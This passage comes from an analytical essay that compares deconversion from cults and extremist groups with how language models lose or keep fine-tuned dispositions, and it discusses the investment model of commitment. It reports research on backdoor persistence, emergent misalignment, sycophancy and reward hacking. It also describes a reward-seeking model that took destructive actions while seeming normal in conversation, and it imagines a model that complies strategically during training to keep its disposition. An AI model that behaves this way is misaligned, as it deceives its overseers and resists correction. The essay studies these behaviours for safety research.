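| Loss under unrelated experience or training | Activism fell by 0.30 standard deviations after men left prison in Texas | 88% of a trained value, in de la Fuente and Conmy's test |
| Loss under targeted correction | 63% of abducted converts left after deprogramming | GPT-4o's misaligned answers fell from 15% to 0.1% |
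| Return after apparent loss | 3.1% of released American extremists offended again | Misaligned answers rose from 3.6% to 17.4% after renewed bad training |

Only the figures for targeted correction are roughly comparable, because in both cases somebody tried to undo a disposition and checked the result soon afterwards. Even these figures use different units, people for the human figure and answers for the model figure.

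There is no comparable figure for the effect of unrelated experience on converts. Everyone who joins a movement continues to have experiences unrelated to it, so researchers cannot separate their effect from the ordinary rate of leaving. The Texas study is a poor substitute because the men were ordinary prisoners who had not recently joined anything.

The figures for return are the hardest to compare. The human figure varies about twentyfold depending on the study, and is as high as 61% among terrorists who wrote autobiographies. The model figure comes from deliberately giving a corrected model another 6,000 bad examples, which has no counterpart in the human studies.

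### Why years and training steps do not convert

Training updates can't be reliably converted into human time, because the effect of an update depends on the learning rate, which researchers choose. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. If GPT-4o's 35 updates of targeted correction equalled the average deprogramming of 8.5 days, the backdoor would last about a week at the higher rate and more than two months at the lower one. How much experience a year represents also varies, since a member who lives in a commune gets far more exposure to its teachings than someone who attends a weekly meeting.

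A ratio avoids the problem of units. We can divide the time it takes to undo a disposition by the time it took to form. Carter, the former white supremacist, said he learned to hate in under two years and needed nine to unlearn it, which gives a ratio above 4.5. GPT-4o needed roughly 94 updates to become misaligned and 35 to recover:

35 / 94 ≈ 0.4

The model looks more than ten times easier to change than Carter, but the two measures have different endpoints. Carter was describing the end of his hatred, while the 35 updates only brought GPT-4o's score on 44 questions close to zero. On a wider set of questions, Wang and colleagues found some kinds of misbehaviour still above their normal level after 180 updates. If we count the updates needed to remove those too, the ratio is at least 1.9, which is much closer to Carter's. We can't tell what is typical from one man's recollection and one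 model, but researchers could collect this ratio for many people and models.

### What holds people in a movement

Members seldom stay in a group because of doctrine alone. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes people who have cut off everyone outside the group, given it all their money and come to depend on it for work and housing. Some do not know which organisations could help them leave, or distrust those organisations after years of hostility to "the system". Others have serious doubts but stay because admitting a mistake about a major life decision is humiliating.

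These costs grow with time. CREST Security Review describes converts whose early enthusiasm fades while they marry, have children and break with old friends. A member can therefore find it harder to leave even as their conviction weakens. That would explain why Galanter's engaged couples hardly ever left, although their well-being was below average. According to another CREST article, people can overcome even these accumulated costs.

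Identity can also keep people committed. CREST warns that if others define a person by their beliefs, directly attacking those beliefs may push the person to defend them and become more extreme. Newcombe writes in *How to get someone out of a cult* that people who leave have to build new social ties and a new understanding of who they are.

### The investment model

Researchers on terrorism often sort reasons for leaving into pushes, such as burnout or disappointment with leaders, and pulls, such as a job offer or an amnesty. A list like this can't explain why the same event makes one person leave and has no effect on another. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan (2014), in *Turning away from terrorism*, propose using the investment model instead. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues developed it in the 1980s and first tested it on romantic relationships and friendships. In its simplest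 form,

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

satisfaction = actual (rewards − costs) − expected (rewards − costs)

Commitment here means how likely people are to stay and how bound they feel. Alternatives means how good their lives could be elsewhere. Investments include what they have put in, such as time and money, and what they would lose by leaving, such as friends. For terrorists, Altier and colleagues also count the threats a group makes against anyone who leaves.

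Some invented numbers show how a disappointed member can still be a committed one. A new recruit expects rewards to exceed costs by 6 points, but they exceed them by only 2, so her satisfaction is −4. If her alternatives are worth 3 and her investments 1, her commitment is

−4 − 3 + 1 = −6

and she will probably leave. Another member is just as disappointed, but after ten years his alternatives have shrunk to 1 and his investments have grown to 9. His commitment is

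−4 − 1 + 9 = 4

so he will probably stay.

Under the model, an amnesty or a cash payment should have little effect on someone who finds the cause deeply satisfying, but may be enough for someone who joined for the money. Belief has no term of its own in the formula and matters only through the other terms. Altier and colleagues give the example of a suicide bomber who sees a small child just before the attack. Going on immediately becomes emotionally harder, and the bomber may walk away while still believing in the cause.

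Research on new religious movements is consistent with this. The sociologist James Aho, cited in a review by Altier and colleagues, found that defectors typically cut ties with the group first and then begin to lose the beliefs those ties supported. David Bromley, another sociologist, observed that people who leave often keep believing the group's doctrine.

The evidence for the investment model is good, but it comes mostly from studies of ordinary commitments such as relationships and jobs. A meta-analysis of 52 studies with 11,582 participants found that satisfaction, alternatives and expectations explained more than two-thirds of the variation in commitment, and that commitment strongly predicted who stayed. Altier and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test the model on terrorists. Altier, Boyle and Horgan later found that marriage, children and work did not commonly protect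 people from returning to terrorism, which is discouraging because, under the model, all three would count as better alternatives.

The formula also describes a single moment and explains little about how people leave. Altier and colleagues describe that process using the work of the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, who interviewed 185 people who had left roles such as spouse, member of the clergy or convict. In her account, people begin with vague doubts, try out other roles, reach a turning point and finally build an identity as an "ex". Altier and colleagues doubt that everyone goes through these stages in order, but they think the process can reinforce itself, because someone who tries out a new role makes new friends, who make it easier to leave.

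### Which parts have a counterpart in a model

Reinforcement learning has rough counterparts to satisfaction and alternatives. GRPO uses an answer's score only relative to the scores of others in its group, much as Rusbult's formula counts rewards only relative to expectations. A model that always cheats therefore produces no better answers to learn from, like a member who knows no other way of life. Supervised fine-tuning supplies honest examples, much as an exit programme might offer a job that the member could not have found.

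However, only the arithmetic is similar. The training procedure makes the comparison, and stops making it when training ends. These experiments give us no reason to think that the model itself is content or discontented.

A person's investments in a commitment have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Each training update depends on the current weights, the current examples and the training settings, but not directly on how much effort went into a disposition. Long training can still matter if it leaves the weights harder to change, which may be why backdoors in Llama 70B became more persistent. But investments keep a person committed because she would lose other things she values if she left. A model would be comparable if removing the disposition also removed useful abilities.

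De la Fuente and Conmy found the opposite. Teaching Qwen the philosophy of impermanence with another model's answers had lowered its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. As the everyday training gradually removed the value, the score recovered, so in the terms of the investment model, leaving involved no loss. But mixing some of Qwen's own answers into the original training prevented most of the drop in score while keeping the value.

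People also entrench their beliefs by choosing friends who share them and reading things that support them. Something similar can happen to a model if developers train it on its own output. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that make a model's answers more consistent with each other, for example by having it write several answers and training it on the one it is most confident in. The study applied seven such methods to 108 models with planted flaws.

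Whether choosing among answers makes a flaw worse depends on which answers score highest. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers, and we train it on the highest-scoring of three. If flattering answers always score higher, the chosen answer will be flattering unless all three are honest:

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

If honest answers always score higher, the chosen answer will be flattering only when all three are:

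0.6³ ≈ 22%

In the experiments, the training generally weakened emergent misalignment and reward hacking but strengthened sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that self-agreement reinforces stable habits and weakens brittle ones. Choosing among answers explained only part of the effect, because training on the model's own answers without selection produced much of the improvement in the brittle cases.

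This is the closest these experiments come to a model entrenching itself. But a developer still had to set up the loop, and emergent misalignment, which most resembles a conversion, usually weakened.

### How much the main differences matter

A model's weights stay the same until somebody trains them, while a human commitment needs upkeep from meetings, rituals and like-minded friends. This difference matters less in practice because developers often train their models further, and the charter experiment showed that a model's values also need upkeep once training resumes. Some human attitudes also last without upkeep. Jackson, for example, raged at his daughter about bloodlines more than 15 years after he left the white supremacist movement.

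People usually choose to deconvert, whereas developers choose what a model trains on. If choice were the crucial difference, people who were forced out should look more like retrained models. To some extent they do, since deprogramming often changed converts' visible behaviour within days and left everyone unsure what they still believed. But converts could return to their groups, whereas a model can't leave its training. Of the 62 abducted converts, 17 went back and were still members when Langone surveyed their parents.

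Studies of terrorists could extend this comparison. Peace Science Digest describes how researchers classified 170 exits in terrorists' autobiographies by whether they were voluntary and whether an individual or a whole group left. Involuntary individual exits are the closest match to retraining.

Developers choose the training, so a measurement of how well a model's disposition persists reflects their method as much as the disposition. For example, Qwen3-4B almost stopped cheating after supervised fine-tuning but did not improve after GRPO. A model that could tell when developers were training it might also comply strategically to keep its disposition. Its good behaviour afterwards would then be as hard to interpret as a prisoner's in a deradicalization programme.

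The most useful difference is that the people who stay in a movement are a selected group, while a model is one system that researchers can copy and rerun. Researchers can save copies at several points in training and correct each in the same way, which they can't do with converts. Comparing the copies can show that a disposition hardens even when nobody has dropped out.

Selection can still affect model research in other ways. Africa and Mani left out runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the intended flaw, much as a count of leavers includes only people who had joined. Eighty training runs from one model may differ only in their random starting points and the order of their examples, whereas eighty recruits differ in upbringing, friends and reasons for joining. A result from one model is therefore more like a detailed study of one convert than a survey of eighty.

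People who leave a movement keep meeting reminders of it, while a backdoor's trigger may never appear in later training. The trigger's absence does not reliably protect the backdoor. Training on ordinary programming work made one backdoor in coding agents far less reliable, although the trigger never appeared. Reminders do not reliably weaken people's reactions either, since contact with old associates made terrorists who had left more likely to return.

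What follows a reminder may matter more than how often it comes. A model learns to ignore its trigger if training pairs the trigger with good answers, but relearns the old behaviour if training pairs it with the old answers. Similarly, hearing a white power song among cheering friends may affect a former skinhead differently from hearing it alone in his car. Brent, who kept listening to the music while rejecting its lyrics, never went back to the movement.

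### The case that the comparison is informative

Converts and language models are so different that a pattern found in both is unlikely to be peculiar to either. New commitments are often fragile in both. Recruits left the Unification Church far faster than long-standing members did, and backdoors in Llama 70B were generally easier to remove early in their training. Traces of an old commitment can also remain in both. Former believers can keep their moral concerns, and GPT-4o's toxic persona feature can stay partly active.

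In both people and models, professed values can also differ from behavior. The charter model still endorsed its charter in conversation after it had learned to choose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues compare this with Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model that Qi and colleagues studied. It took destructive actions to earn reward but seemed no different from an ordinary model in conversation. Among Barker's Unificationists, professed belief was also a poor predictor of how long people stayed.

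The residue and the gap between words and actions could have the same cause. Parents, parole officers and training algorithms can respond only to observable behaviour. Nobody corrects a feeling that never affects what a person does in front of others, and training puts little pressure on an internal pattern that does not affect the model's training answers. Correcting only someone's actions may leave her words unchanged, and the reverse can also happen.

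If this explanation is right, researchers in each field can borrow the other's methods. Psychologists could look for the cues that bring a reaction back, as model researchers do, instead of asking people whether they have changed. Model researchers could more often use a comparison group that never had the disposition, as studies of religious residue do.

### The case that the likenesses are superficial

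The same patterns appear in almost anything that learns. Someone who quits the piano after three lessons forgets most of it, while someone who quits after ten years still taps out fingerings on the table and may be able to explain a technique she can no longer perform. Piano playing therefore shows early fragility, residue and a gap between what a person says and does, but nobody would use it to predict how long religious converts will stay.

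The patterns may also have different causes in people and models. A movement can lose its less committed members early, but this kind of sorting cannot happen inside one model. The charter model's choices probably stopped matching what it said because its profit examples were about crews, not conversation. People, by contrast, may fail to act on their professed values because they are afraid, want to please or lack willpower.

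The misaligned model may not have formed a new commitment. If fine-tuning only amplifies a bad character from pretraining, as in the account Vetter and colleagues describe, the model differs from a convert to the Unification Church, who had no latent Unificationist character before she converted. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. To test this, the researchers had models play a range of characters and fill in questionnaires, then compared the answers of the original models with those of models fine-tuned on harmful or harmless data. If the proposal is correct, some of the misbehaviour comes from this damage rather than from adopting a bad character, and re-alignment partly repairs the damage.

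Arcadia Alignment found that planted behaviours often come with other damage to the model. A disposition that disappears easily from a damaged model may therefore tell us little about how long one formed in ordinary training would last.

The piano example shows that these patterns are not special to commitments. Researchers can still use them as general facts about learning to decide where to look for residue, but the similarities between people and models don't justify applying a rate or a duration from one to the other. A commitment differs from a skill mostly in the losses that the investment model describes, such as losing friends or having to leave home. A pianist who stops playing risks little of this, and a retrained model risks none of it.
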